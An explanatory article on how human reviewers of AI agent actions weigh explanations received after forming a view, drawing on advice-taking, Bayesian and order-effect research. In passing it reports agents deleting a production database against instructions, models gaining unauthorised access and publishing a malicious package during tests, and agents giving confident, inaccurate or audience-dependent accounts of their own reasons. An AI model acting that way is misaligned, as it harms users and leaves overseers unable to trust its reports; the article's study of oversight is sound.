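# Whether human reviewers of AI actions can still be moved by explanations offered after they have formed a view

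## How a reviewer comes to judge an AI's action before hearing its reasons

In human review of AI actions, a person judges something that an AI system has done or is about to do. The reviewer may let the action go ahead, reverse it, report it as a fault, or decide who is responsible for the damage. The practice has grown with AI agents, which are programs built on large language models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, running commands, editing files, sending messages and querying databases. Much of the evidence on everyday review comes from coding agents, which carry out such tasks for software developers.

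An AI agent can usually explain its actions in ordinary text, but reviewers often read the explanation after they have seen the action and formed an opinion of it. Whether the explanation can still change that opinion depends partly on how people judge in general and partly on who sees what during the review, and in which order. Jurors often keep their early verdicts, for example, while people often revise judgements of blame readily.

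### A deleted folder

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to tidy up a software project and tells it not to delete anything. A colleague later reviews the log of the agent's commands and finds that it deleted a folder. Because the instruction was clear and the log shows the command, the reviewer judges the deletion a violation. The reviewer then asks the agent why it deleted the folder, and the agent answers that the folder held passwords exposed to the public.

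A *first view* is the opinion the reviewer held before asking, whether or not the reviewer wrote it down. A *recorded verdict* is a first view that the reviewer has entered somewhere, for example by ticking "violation" on a form or giving the agent 2 out of 10 for following instructions. A *late explanation* is any account of an action that reaches the reviewer after the first view has formed. The agent's answer is a late explanation. So are reasons the agent wrote into the log before it touched the folder, if the reviewer reads the command first and the reasons afterwards.

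A late explanation can be a bare explanation, a justification or an excuse. In a *bare explanation*, the agent says why it acted without appealing to a rule or value, as in "I removed the folder because my clean-up step listed it as out of place." In a *justification*, the agent names the rule or value that its action served and says why it took priority, for example that anyone on the internet could read the passwords, and that keeping them secret mattered more than keeping the folder. In an *excuse*, the agent denies intent or control, for example by saying that it meant only to list the folder's contents and a faulty script deleted it. By these definitions, the answer in the example falls a little short of a justification, because it states a fact but leaves the reviewer to work out which value was at stake and why that value outranked a direct instruction.

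The fact itself, if true, is *mitigating information*, meaning any fact that lowers the blame or penalty an action deserves, regardless of its source. The reviewer could have learned this one from someone on the security team or from a backup copy of the folder.

*Anchoring* occurs when an early number or judgement influences a reviewer's later ones more than it deserves to as evidence. A reviewer who stays fairly critical after hearing the agent's explanation may be weighing the log correctly, since it still shows that the agent broke an instruction. Suppose the reviewer first rates the action 2 out of 10, then raises the rating to 4 after the explanation. If similar colleagues who read the log and the explanation together settle on 6, the two-point gap suggests anchoring, but if they also settle on 4, the comparison gives no sign of it.

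A *premature verdict* is a firm decision that a reviewer reaches before hearing the relevant evidence. A reviewer who sees that an agent was told "delete nothing" and then issued a delete command will inevitably form a view, and it is reasonable to think "this looks like a violation, unless there was a reason." That view becomes a premature verdict when the reviewer decides the matter without asking the agent for its reasons or finding out what was in the folder. Pausing the agent in the meantime is a precaution that leaves the question open.

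A real and much worse case occurred on 24 April 2026, when a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reported. The agent was Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The resulting outage lasted 30 hours, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor. PocketOS had told the agent never to run destructive or irreversible commands unless the user asked for them. When the founder, Jer Crane, demanded an explanation, the agent wrote an account of the rules it had broken, according to the technology site Notebookcheck. This confession neither justified nor excused the deletion, and it gave Crane little reason to think better of it. The folder case is harder because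 the agent's answer includes information that the reviewer could not have learned from the command.

### Where the reasons arrive

When an agent stops midway, shows a command and asks for permission to run it, a person can judge the action and hear the reasons for it before it happens. *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser tool that shows the proposed command next to a plain-language explanation, a list of the files it will affect and a comparison of the old and new text. The paper demonstrates the tool with walkthroughs and no controlled user study, so its effect on people's decisions is unknown. One of the 203 developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) wanted an agent to "clearly explain what it changed before asking me to approve it".

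Reviewers may do little judging at this point. In the same survey, 64% of developers said that they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among developers who carefully read most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was 61%. Usage data in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) show that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the same agent's plans. A high approval rate proves little when most commands are harmless, so Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one request, partway through, showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

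Anthropic published these numbers to explain why an automated check would replace the requests, so it had a reason to make manual approval look bad. The testers also had no data of their own to lose. But the independent survey supports the same conclusion, and together they suggest that a reviewer's first view of a pending action is often "probably fine", formed without really reading the command. Since 14 August 2026, the automated check has been the default for new sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on several subscription plans. It blocks the actions it classes as risky and lets the rest go ahead. People who use it will mostly judge an agent's actions after they happen.

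For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at a single technology company. The developers talked about reviewing finished work more than any other form of oversight, and they rarely watched an agent live. An agent's reasons appear in remarks between its steps and in a summary at the end, and the reviewer decides when to read them. One developer went straight to the changed code and worked through it file by file. Someone who works this way reads any explanation only after seeing the code. Another skimmed the agent's reasoning and closing summary and checked that the work agreed with them. This brings the explanation in earlier but lets the agent's description frame the rest of the review, which is risky because the description may be wrong. A third developer estimated that an agent was wrong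 about why it had done something 10% of the time, and always confident.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, note that users often have to judge an agent's work from its final output and scattered fragments of the record. They gave 20 regular users of agents a diagram of the steps an agent had taken in runs containing errors, reconstructed from the record. The diagram helped participants understand the runs and spot errors, but participants succeeded mainly when they checked several sources of evidence against each other. Such a diagram shows what the agent did, so for the deleted folder it would show the deletion clearly but might still leave out the passwords.

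An incident investigator nearly always learns of the damage first, then reads the log, and hears the AI's reasons last, perhaps only because somebody thought to ask. This order puts the explanation at a disadvantage. There may be no log to read, since only 20% of the developers in the approval survey by Wu and colleagues reported logging or auditing what their agents did. Where good records exist, reasons can come from the reasoning the model wrote down while it was acting and from its answers to questions afterwards. Both are late explanations if the investigator has already formed a view, but only the answers could have been shaped by the investigator's questions.

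Someone who appeals is asking for a recorded verdict to be reopened, so their reasons come late by design. The developer who runs the agent might contest the "violation" mark and cite the passwords as grounds. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard from the company Brightbeam AI, describes records that would make such a hearing possible. In one of its scenarios, an agent drafts a reply to a customer and proposes a credit above the policy limit. A reviewer changes the amount and notes why, the case passes to another reviewer, and weeks later an auditor replays the whole sequence. This is escalation followed by audit, not quite an appeal, but the records preserve the original decision, the evidence behind it and the reviewer's grounds, without which nobody could tell whether a later explanation added anything.

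Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*), people who oversee an AI system that the Act classes as high-risk must be able to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an AI's output automatically or too much. The article does not mention an opposite bias, such as clinging to a first view against good reasons, or specify whether overseers should hear the system's reasons before or after judging.

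These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products. An ordinary coding agent like the one in the example would probably fall outside both groups.

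### What counts as a good change of mind

Whether the reviewer's opinion changes at all after the agent mentions the passwords is a question about behaviour, which we can answer by comparing the opinion before and after.

It is harder to judge whether the reviewer's view changes as much as the new evidence warrants, because that requires a standard for how much the exposed passwords should count. Deleting the folder does not make the passwords safe, since somebody may have copied them already, and the real remedy is to change them. The agent could perhaps have closed off public access instead, or stopped and asked. So even a true explanation might justify a milder judgment without clearing the agent entirely. A reviewer has probably given the explanation too little weight if their view barely changes, and too much if they declare the agent blameless.

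A reviewer can adjust their judgment in proportion to the agent's explanation and still reach the wrong conclusion. If the agent says the folder held passwords but it actually held holiday photographs, even a small, seemingly reasonable softening takes the reviewer further from the truth. A true explanation can also count against the agent, for instance if it found the passwords by opening files it had no permission to read.

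Anthropic ran into this problem in 2026 while investigating incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In mitigation, the test instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The models also wrote repeatedly, while acting, that they were in a simulation. Anthropic's first report, on 30 July, largely accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures.

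Anthropic's later assessment was harsher. The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software library, where 15 systems installed it. Investigators reran the model from points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that its surroundings were real did not meaningfully change its behaviour; it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its answers to follow-up questions were inconsistent, and it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see the reply. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed. The investigators were examining their own company's product, but the revision went against the company's interest, which makes it easier to believe. The model's own account had made the earlier judgement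 more lenient, wrongly so at least for Mythos 5.

### Advice and accounts of an AI's own action

An AI's account of what it did differs from its advice. Advice is about a case outside the system, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or whether an applicant will repay a loan. The reviewer can look at the same scan, and a researcher who knows the correct diagnosis can score everyone's answers. A reviewer who takes the advice adopts the AI's answer.

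When an AI accounts for its own action, it is explaining the conduct under judgement. The reviewer can check parts of the account, such as whether the folder held passwords and whether the public could reach it. It is much harder to establish whether the agent deleted the folder because of the passwords, and doing so may take experiments like Anthropic's reruns. The reviewer's task is different too, because accepting the explanation does not settle the verdict. A reviewer can believe everything the agent says about the passwords and still hold that it should have asked first.

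Most experiments concern AI advice. In reviewing earlier research on oversight, Dhanorkar and colleagues say that the empirical work consists largely of controlled studies in which people check AI outputs on mostly artificial tasks, and that the wider literature has mostly dealt with conventional AI rather than agents. Such studies can show how far people shift when an AI disagrees with them, but they are weaker evidence on whether a justification softens blame, because their participants usually have nobody to blame. The surveys, interviews and usage figures on coding agents cover the relevant kind of action and show when people look at it, but they do not measure a reviewer's opinion before and after the agent explains itself.

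## Measuring whether a reviewer moved, and how far they should have

Psychologists who study advice have long used a task in which one person, the judge, answers a question, sees an advisor's answer and may then revise their own. AI researchers have adapted this judge-advisor task by making an AI the advisor. For studying late explanations, the methods from this work are more useful than the results, because the results describe how people weigh advice.

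### Four designs

The simplest design records the reviewer's judgement before and after the explanation. The reviewer of the deleted folder scores the seriousness of the breach from 0 to 100, reads the agent's reasons and scores it again. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Twenty of them collected each answer twice, largely because most measures of reliance require a first answer.

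This design shows how far each person moved, but not why. Some reviewers would give a different score if you just asked again, and those who began with an unusually harsh score will on average give a milder one the second time. Participants who read an explanation and then get the same question again may also guess that the experimenter wants a new answer, and give one. Others will repeat their first score to avoid looking inconsistent. An experimenter can find out how much of the movement comes from asking twice by having a comparison group answer twice with nothing new in between.

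A full-information control is a group that sees the log and the explanation together and judges once, like the colleagues in the earlier anchoring example. If this group averages 50 while the reviewers who scored twice finish at 65, the explanation counted for less because it came late, provided people were assigned to the groups at random. Treating 50 as the score reviewers should have reached also assumes that the control group doesn't share a mistake. If the agent's story about passwords is false and everyone believes it, 50 is too lenient.

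*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues that made nearly this comparison with AI advice. Some participants saw a defendant's profile together with an AI's estimate of the risk of re-arrest. Others made their own prediction first, then revised it after seeing the estimate. Fogliato's team found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups.

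A reviewer who has written down "80" might resist an explanation because they already hold an opinion or because they have recorded it. To separate these effects, an experimenter can ask some reviewers to read the log, take a minute to decide what they think, and write nothing until they have read the explanation. Suppose reviewers who see the log and explanation together average 50, this silent group averages 56, and those who record a score before the explanation average 65. Forming a view early then accounts for 6 points and recording it for another 9. But the experimenter can't check what the silent reviewers first thought, because asking them would make them record it. The 6-point gap might be small because early opinions are easy to shift, or because the silent reviewers never formed any.

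The experimenter can also vary the order, so that half the reviewers read the log before the explanation, half read it after, and everyone scores once at the end. Both halves see the same material, so a difference larger than chance must come from the order. If the reviewers who read the log first are harsher, the earlier material had more weight, and if they are milder, the later material did. Neither result shows which half is more accurate. Putting the explanation first is also awkward, because one like "I deleted the folder because it held exposed passwords" already reveals the action. In practice the experimenter can hold back only details, such as the exact command and the instruction not to delete anything.

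### How far a score moved

For numerical judgements, the standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Say the reviewer first gives the deletion a severity of 80, the explanation implies a severity of 40, and the reviewer settles on 70. The reviewer moved by 70 − 80 = −10, out of a possible 40 − 80 = −40, so the weight of advice is 0.25. A reviewer who ignored the explanation would score 0, one who moved to 40 would score 1, and one who raised the severity to 90 would score −0.25.

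An agent that mentions passwords gives reasons rather than a number like an adviser's "40", so somebody has to turn those reasons into a score. *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates* suggests a way to do this, using a similarly subjective rating. Participants rated the trustworthiness of faces from 0 to 100 and then saw, as advice, the average rating from 199 earlier participants. A researcher could likewise ask a panel to score the deletion using the log and the explanation, then use the panel's average in place of the adviser's 40.

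How to interpret 0.25 depends on this choice. If 40 is what a careful panel concludes from all the evidence, a reviewer who now has the same evidence should probably move most of the way to 40, and 0.25 is too little. If 40 is one colleague's opinion of the same log, the usual standard is 0.5, because averaging two independent and equally good estimates tends to cancel some of the error in each.

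People generally fall short of that standard. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. The weight was 0.32 when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. With a neutral description, people moved 55% of the way toward the advice on subjective or uncertain questions and 35% on questions with a definite answer. A severity score is closer to the subjective kind, so a reviewer might give a colleague's number more weight than the overall average suggests, but the same may not hold for an agent defending itself.

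The formula fails when the explanation implies the score the reviewer already gave, because the denominator is then zero. When the two scores are close, it can produce extreme values. If the reviewer starts at 80, the explanation implies 78 and the final score is 70, the weight of advice is 5. Researchers often trim such values to fit between 0 and 1, but Bailey and colleagues point out that counting every move away from the advice as zero pushes the average up. For late explanations, this would also hide the reviewers who moved away because the agent's excuse annoyed them, and an organisation would want to know about them.

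Averages can also hide differences between reviewers, a problem that Soll and Larrick noticed and *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reports. A mean weight of 0.25 suggests that everyone gave the advice a little credit. But if three reviewers stay at 80 and a fourth drops to the advised 40, the mean is also 0.25, even though nobody compromised. Studies need to show the individual scores alongside the mean.

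### Pathologists and an AI's estimates

Nearly all the experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis used lay people or crowd workers, which makes a recent study of professionals valuable. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff, 25 of them qualified pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later they repeated the task on the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. A ten-second countdown ran for half the images in each round.

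Rosbach and colleagues found an average weight of 0.51 on the AI's figure, with averages of 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. They used a variant of the weight of advice, which divides the distance a person moved by that distance plus the distance still left to the AI's figure. The variant always lies between 0 and 1. It gives the same 0.25 as before for the reviewer who went from 80 to 70, but for a reviewer who moved away from the AI's figure, from 80 to 90, it gives about 0.17, which looks like a small concession. Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a regression, a statistical model that predicts the final estimate from the person's own first estimate and the AI's. The fitted weights were 0.55 on the first estimate and 0.44 on the AI's.

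Rosbach and colleagues had no group that did both rounds without the AI. Experts rarely give exactly the same estimate twice, and because the variant ignores direction, it counts any variation as movement toward the AI. The regression has a similar problem, because the AI's figure and a pathologist's second estimate both track the true percentage and would agree to some extent even if the pathologist never saw the AI's figure. Some of the 0.51 is probably real influence, given that it rose under time pressure, but we can't tell how much from this study.

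The two-week gap also limits the result. It kept participants from remembering the images, but it probably also made them forget their first estimates. Someone who reads an agent's reasons a minute after ticking "violation" has a fresh opinion to defend.

### When the verdict is yes or no

Many reviews end in a choice, such as "violation" or "no violation", so researchers can't measure how far the reviewer moved and count switches instead. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch rate as the number of times a person switched to the AI's answer, divided by the number of times the person and the AI disagreed at first.

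The switch rate depends on which cases are counted in the denominator. If a reviewer disagrees with the AI on 20 cases out of 100 and switches on 5 of them, the switch rate is 25%, but dividing by all 100 cases gives 5%. The pathology study uses the second method. It checked which estimates fell on the wrong side of 25% tumour cells, a threshold for one kind of DNA test, and reported that the AI led people to abandon a correct answer about 7% of the time. That is 38 out of all 560 estimates made with the AI, a total that includes those where the person and the AI had agreed from the start.

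*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that when a person's first answer matches the AI's, researchers cannot tell whether the person relied on the AI or kept to their own judgement.

The switch rate includes both corrections and mistakes. In the pathology study, 29 switches to the AI's side were right and 38 were wrong, although the estimates as a whole became more accurate with the AI's help. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two measures that have since become common. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person followed the AI, among those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is the share in which the person kept their own answer, among those where they were right at first and the AI was wrong. A low score on the first means under-reliance on the AI, and a low score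 on the second means over-reliance.

Schemmer and colleagues tested both measures on 200 crowd workers, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Everyone answered, saw the AI's verdict and answered again, and half of them also saw which words had influenced that verdict. The highlighted words raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance hardly changed, at 71.9% without the highlighting and 69.5% with it. So these workers mostly kept their first answer whether it was right or wrong, and the explanations corrected some errors without a clear increase in new ones, which a single switch rate would not have shown.

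To apply this pair of measures to late explanations, a researcher needs cases with a known answer. The researcher could plant some logs in which the agent's reasons are true and excuse the action, and others in which the agent made up its reasons. The measures would then be the share of overly harsh verdicts that reviewers soften after a true explanation, and the share of correct verdicts that they keep after a false one.

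Guo and colleagues object to defining good reliance as following the AI when it is right and refusing when it is wrong, because a reviewer who doesn't know which case is which can make the best choice on the available evidence and still be wrong. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who uses the same information perfectly. They attribute part of the shortfall to switching to the AI's answer too often or too rarely, and the rest to switching on the wrong cases. Suppose a reviewer and an AI disagree about 20 yes-or-no cases and the AI is right in 10. Switching 10 times is the right number, but a reviewer who switches on the 10 where the AI is wrong will get all 20 wrong.

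Separating how often people follow an AI from which questions they follow it on changed the interpretation of an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Participants followed the AI somewhat too often, which hurt their performance a little, but following it on the wrong questions hurt far more. If reviewers of agents have the same trouble, telling them to be more or less open to explanations will not help much.

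### How far the reviewer should have moved

Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how evidence should change a probability, gives a benchmark for single cases. It is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

"Violation" here means a breach without adequate justification, so the deletion was either a violation or justified. After reading the log, the reviewer is 80% sure it was a violation, which is odds of 4 to 1. The agent then gives its explanation about the passwords, which is four times as likely if the deletion was justified as if it was a violation. The likelihood ratio for a violation is therefore 1/4. The new odds are 4 × 1/4 = 1, so the reviewer should now be 50% sure it was a violation.

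Suppose a reviewer is 80% confident that a deletion was unjustified, then reads an explanation that is four times as likely if the deletion was justified as if it was not. Their confidence should fall to 50%. A reviewer who stops at 70% has moved 10 of the 30 percentage points, a third of the way. Their odds have gone from 4:1 to 7:3, so they have treated the explanation as about 1.7 times as likely if the deletion was justified, instead of four times.

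This assessment depends on the likelihood ratio of four. If the ratio were two, the warranted probability of a violation would be 67%, and the reviewer at 70% would have been almost right. If it were ten, the warranted probability would be 29%. An experimenter can set the ratio by telling participants, for example, that agents gave this kind of reason after 40% of justified deletions and 10% of violations. Outside the laboratory nobody has such figures, so a researcher who accuses a real reviewer of stubbornness has to defend the ratio they assumed.

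Bayes' rule combines evidence by multiplication, which gives the same result in any order. Reviewers should therefore reach the same answer whether they read the log or the explanation first, as long as they read both and count nothing twice. A researcher can test this by having half the reviewers read the log first and the other half read the explanation first. If the average answers differ because of the order, at least one of the two groups has departed from Bayes' rule, and the researcher can establish this without knowing the likelihood ratio.

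Bayes' rule applies to beliefs about facts. It does not determine how much a fact should excuse an action, so a likelihood ratio cannot settle whether security outranks a direct instruction. For the same reason, a severity score of 80 is not the same as being 80% sure.

Sometimes an explanation should not change the reviewer's view. Language models can produce a plausible reason for almost anything. If this agent would have cited exposed passwords just as often after an unjustified deletion, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reviewer should remain at 80%. The reviewer should also remain at 80% if they had seen the passwords in a backup of the folder before arriving at that figure, because the explanation then repeats a fact they had already taken into account.

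A later paper, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), turns this into a measurement. It takes the best result anyone could achieve from a person's decisions plus a new piece of information, and subtracts the best result achievable from the decisions alone. The difference is close to zero if the information is irrelevant or if the person has already used it. An explanation that only restates the log would score near zero for a reviewer who had read the log well, while the news about the passwords could score higher.

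A yes-or-no form can also miss a justified change in confidence. A reviewer who goes from 80% to 60% confident that an action was a violation may still tick "violation" both times, and the record will show no change. Asking for a confidence figure with each verdict would catch it.

### Collins's objection

In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, Jason Collins (2025) criticizes treating any influence from an AI's answer as a bias. He focuses on a pair of experiments by Rastogi and colleagues, in which crowd workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The experimenters told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice examples that matched this figure. In the first experiment's test, they then reversed some of the AI's predictions, lowering its accuracy to 58%. Workers often followed the wrong predictions, and the experimenters called this anchoring bias.

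Collins replies that the workers sensibly relied on a source they had good reason to trust. Relying on information can make a particular decision worse without being a bias. Bayes' rule supports him. Suppose a worker thinks a student is 70% likely to pass and the AI predicts a fail. If the AI is right 85% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the worker's, the chance of a fail is about 71%, and the worker should follow the AI. If the AI is right only 58% of the time, the chance is about 37% and the worker should not, but the workers had every reason to use the 85% figure.

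The objection also applies to the pathology study, which describes the pull toward the AI's figure as anchoring. The weight of about one half matches what the averaging argument recommends for two equally good estimates, as the paper notes, and the AI made the estimates more accurate overall. The study also found that the pull persisted, more weakly, when the AI's figure was worse than the pathologist's own, but a pathologist looking at one image can't be sure which figure is worse.

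Collins goes further and argues that people usually follow AI too little. He cites Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 studies, in which people working with an AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. This part of his case is weaker, because people who follow an AI about as often as they should, but on the wrong occasions, will also do worse than the AI alone. The reanalysis of the admission questions found that most of the loss was of this kind.

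His main point applies to the stubborn reviewer as much as to the compliant one. A reviewer who stays close to a first view is not necessarily anchored, and showing that the view got too much weight requires either a likelihood ratio or a full-information control. The likelihood ratio is hard to get for an agent's account of its own motives, because no one knows an accuracy rate for such accounts like the 85% in Rastogi's experiment. The control needs only a second group of reviewers, though it will not reveal an error that both groups make.

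## Deciding what the reviewer sees first

Two reviewers can read the same log and explanation and still disagree because they read them in different orders. Psychologists have studied order effects mainly with trivia questions and mock trials, without AI. A 2026 experiment used AI-written summaries of product reviews, which is a little closer to reviewing an agent, but the AI was describing other people's opinions rather than its own actions.

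### A number from a wheel

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. Participants then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

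So a 55-point difference in a meaningless number produced a 20-point difference in the answers, all of it due to anchoring. Collins's objection, that people may be sensibly relying on good information, doesn't apply here, because the number on the wheel had nothing to do with the United Nations.

Tversky and Kahneman argued that this happens because people start from the number, adjust it and stop too soon. To support this, they gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. If students multiply the first few numbers and then adjust upward, the descending version should give them a higher starting point. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending version and 512 for the ascending one. The correct answer is 40,320, so both groups stopped adjusting far too soon.

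A rival explanation is that considering a number brings to mind facts that fit it. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes a test that Englich ran with Mussweiler and Strack. Legal experts read a shoplifting case and rolled loaded dice to set the prosecutor's sentencing demand. They considered whether the demand was too high or too low, then sorted words into incriminating and exculpatory ones. Those who had rolled a high demand recognised the incriminating words much faster than those who had rolled a low one. In a companion experiment, junior lawyers who rolled nine months gave longer sentences than those who rolled three, even though 79% of the participants called the number irrelevant.

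Both mechanisms may be real. According to Englich's review, stopping too soon seems to matter mainly when people choose the starting value themselves and know it is wrong. A reviewer's first view of the deleted folder is their own, but they probably believe it, so the second mechanism seems the more likely danger. Once they have concluded "violation", they may recall the clear instruction and the delete command more easily than anything in the agent's favour. But the wheel experiment gave people no further evidence after the anchor, so it can't show how a first view holds up against a good explanation.

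### When late evidence counts for more

Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model (1992) covers the case where new evidence keeps arriving. Each opinion serves as the anchor for the next:

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ × [s(xₖ) − R]

Here Sₖ₋₁ and Sₖ are a person's belief in a claim before and after the new item, on a scale from 0 to 1. The item's strength is s(xₖ), its weight is wₖ, and R is the reference point the person compares it with. When people treat each item as counting for or against the claim, R is 0 and strength runs from −1 to +1. The weight then depends on what the person already believes. It is β × (1 − Sₖ₋₁) for an item that supports the claim and α × Sₖ₋₁ for an item against it, where β is the person's sensitivity to supporting evidence and α is their sensitivity to opposing evidence.

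Suppose a reviewer starts out 50% confident that the agent's deletion was a violation. The log has a strength of +0.6 and the explanation −0.6, and both sensitivities are 1. A reviewer who reads the log first goes up to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, then down to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32. A reviewer who reads the explanation first goes down to 0.2, then up to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. Under Bayes' rule, two equally strong, opposing items would cancel out and leave both reviewers at 0.5.

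The later item has more influence because contrary evidence can reduce a strong belief by more. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues write in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment* that a larger anchor (the existing belief) increases the impact of the same disconfirming item. In the example, the explanation lowers a belief of 80% by 48 points, to 32%, but lowers a belief of 50% by only 30 points. This suggests that late explanations can still move reviewers, though the reviewer who ends at 32% has been too lenient.

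Order matters only when the evidence is mixed. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, summarise the predictions as strong recency effects (more weight on late items) when information conflicts and no order effect when it all points the same way. If a second damaging item has a strength of 0.2, the formula takes the reviewer from 50% to 84% in either order, passing through 80% in one and 60% in the other.

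The model predicts a primacy effect, in which early items get more weight, in two situations. The first is when people read a few simple items and judge only once at the end, because they anchor on the first item and make a single adjustment for the rest. The second is a long series, because people become less sensitive to new items as it goes on. If a reviewer's sensitivity has fallen to a quarter of its starting level by the time they finish the log, the explanation lowers their belief only from 80% to 68%. When the items are complicated, people tend to update as they go even if nobody asks them to, and late items again count for more.

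The agent's reasons therefore have an advantage when a reviewer hears them after forming a view from a short, damning log, but they may not when the reviewer has worked through hundreds of commands. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) confirmed the recency effect for conflicting evidence, even after participants had training meant to help them understand the task. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applied the model to auditors, who also collect and weigh evidence one piece at a time.

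Mock trials more closely resemble a review that ends in a verdict. In *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017) gave 332 people the case of an employee accused of stealing from the company safe. Participants saw each piece of evidence once and could not go back to it. When the incriminating evidence came first and the exculpatory evidence last, guilty verdicts were about 10 percentage points less common than with a mixed order. The reverse order made them almost 15 points more common. An earlier experiment with 221 people had results in the same direction, but the difference in verdicts could have been due to chance.

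Some participants in the larger experiment also stated a non-binding leaning halfway through. Of those who had seen only incriminating evidence by then, about 60% leaned toward guilty, but only about a third convicted after seeing the exculpatory evidence, so many changed their minds. Their situation resembled that of a reviewer who reads a damning log and then hears a good reason for the action.

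Older trial experiments produced conflicting results on whether early or late evidence has more influence. Reviewing this work, Engel and colleagues cite a clear primacy effect in a 1969 study by Stone and recency effects in several others. One result they report fits the belief-adjustment model well. Kerstholt and Jackson found that people who estimated guilt after every piece of evidence always gave later items more weight, while people who made a single judgment at the end did so only if they had background information.

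### Speaking last in court

*The Last Word in Court* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2005) found that a prosecutor's sentencing demand can influence the sentence the defence recommends. This is a disadvantage of speaking last, as the defence does in German courts, although speaking last should help defendants if late material counts for more. In the study, legal professionals acted as defence lawyers in a rape case in which the prosecutor demanded either 12 or 34 months in prison. Those who faced the higher demand recommended longer sentences for their own client. None reported trying to accommodate the prosecutor, and the strategies they described included asking for the lowest possible sentence and seeking an acquittal.

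The researchers then gave each defence recommendation, together with the demand that had preceded it, to a judge or prosecutor who played the trial judge. These participants also gave longer sentences after the higher demand. The defence spoke last, but the higher demand had already raised its recommendation, which accounted for part of the effect. Experience in criminal law made the participants more confident but did not protect them from being influenced.

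In her 2006 review, Englich suggested that the defence might do better to go first. She cited a shoplifting experiment in which the prosecutor's demand had no anchoring effect if the defence had already asked for one month.

*Combined Anchoring* (Imhoff and Nickolaus, 2021) tested the order of the prosecution's and defence's sentencing demands on 475 German law students and found that it made no difference. In a manslaughter case where the prosecution demanded 153 months and the defence 75, the average sentence was 102.9 months with the prosecution first and 102.6 with the defence first. The size of the demands mattered a good deal. Lowering only the prosecution's demand, to 105 months, cut the average to about 89, and lowering only the defence's, to 27, cut it to about 85.

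This is good evidence against a general advantage for whoever names a number first. It does not contradict the main finding from 2005, because Imhoff and Nickolaus fixed both demands in advance, so the prosecutor's demand could not influence the defence's. Their students could also turn back to an earlier page, as a judge can consult notes. Order may have mattered more in Engel's study partly because participants there could not turn back.

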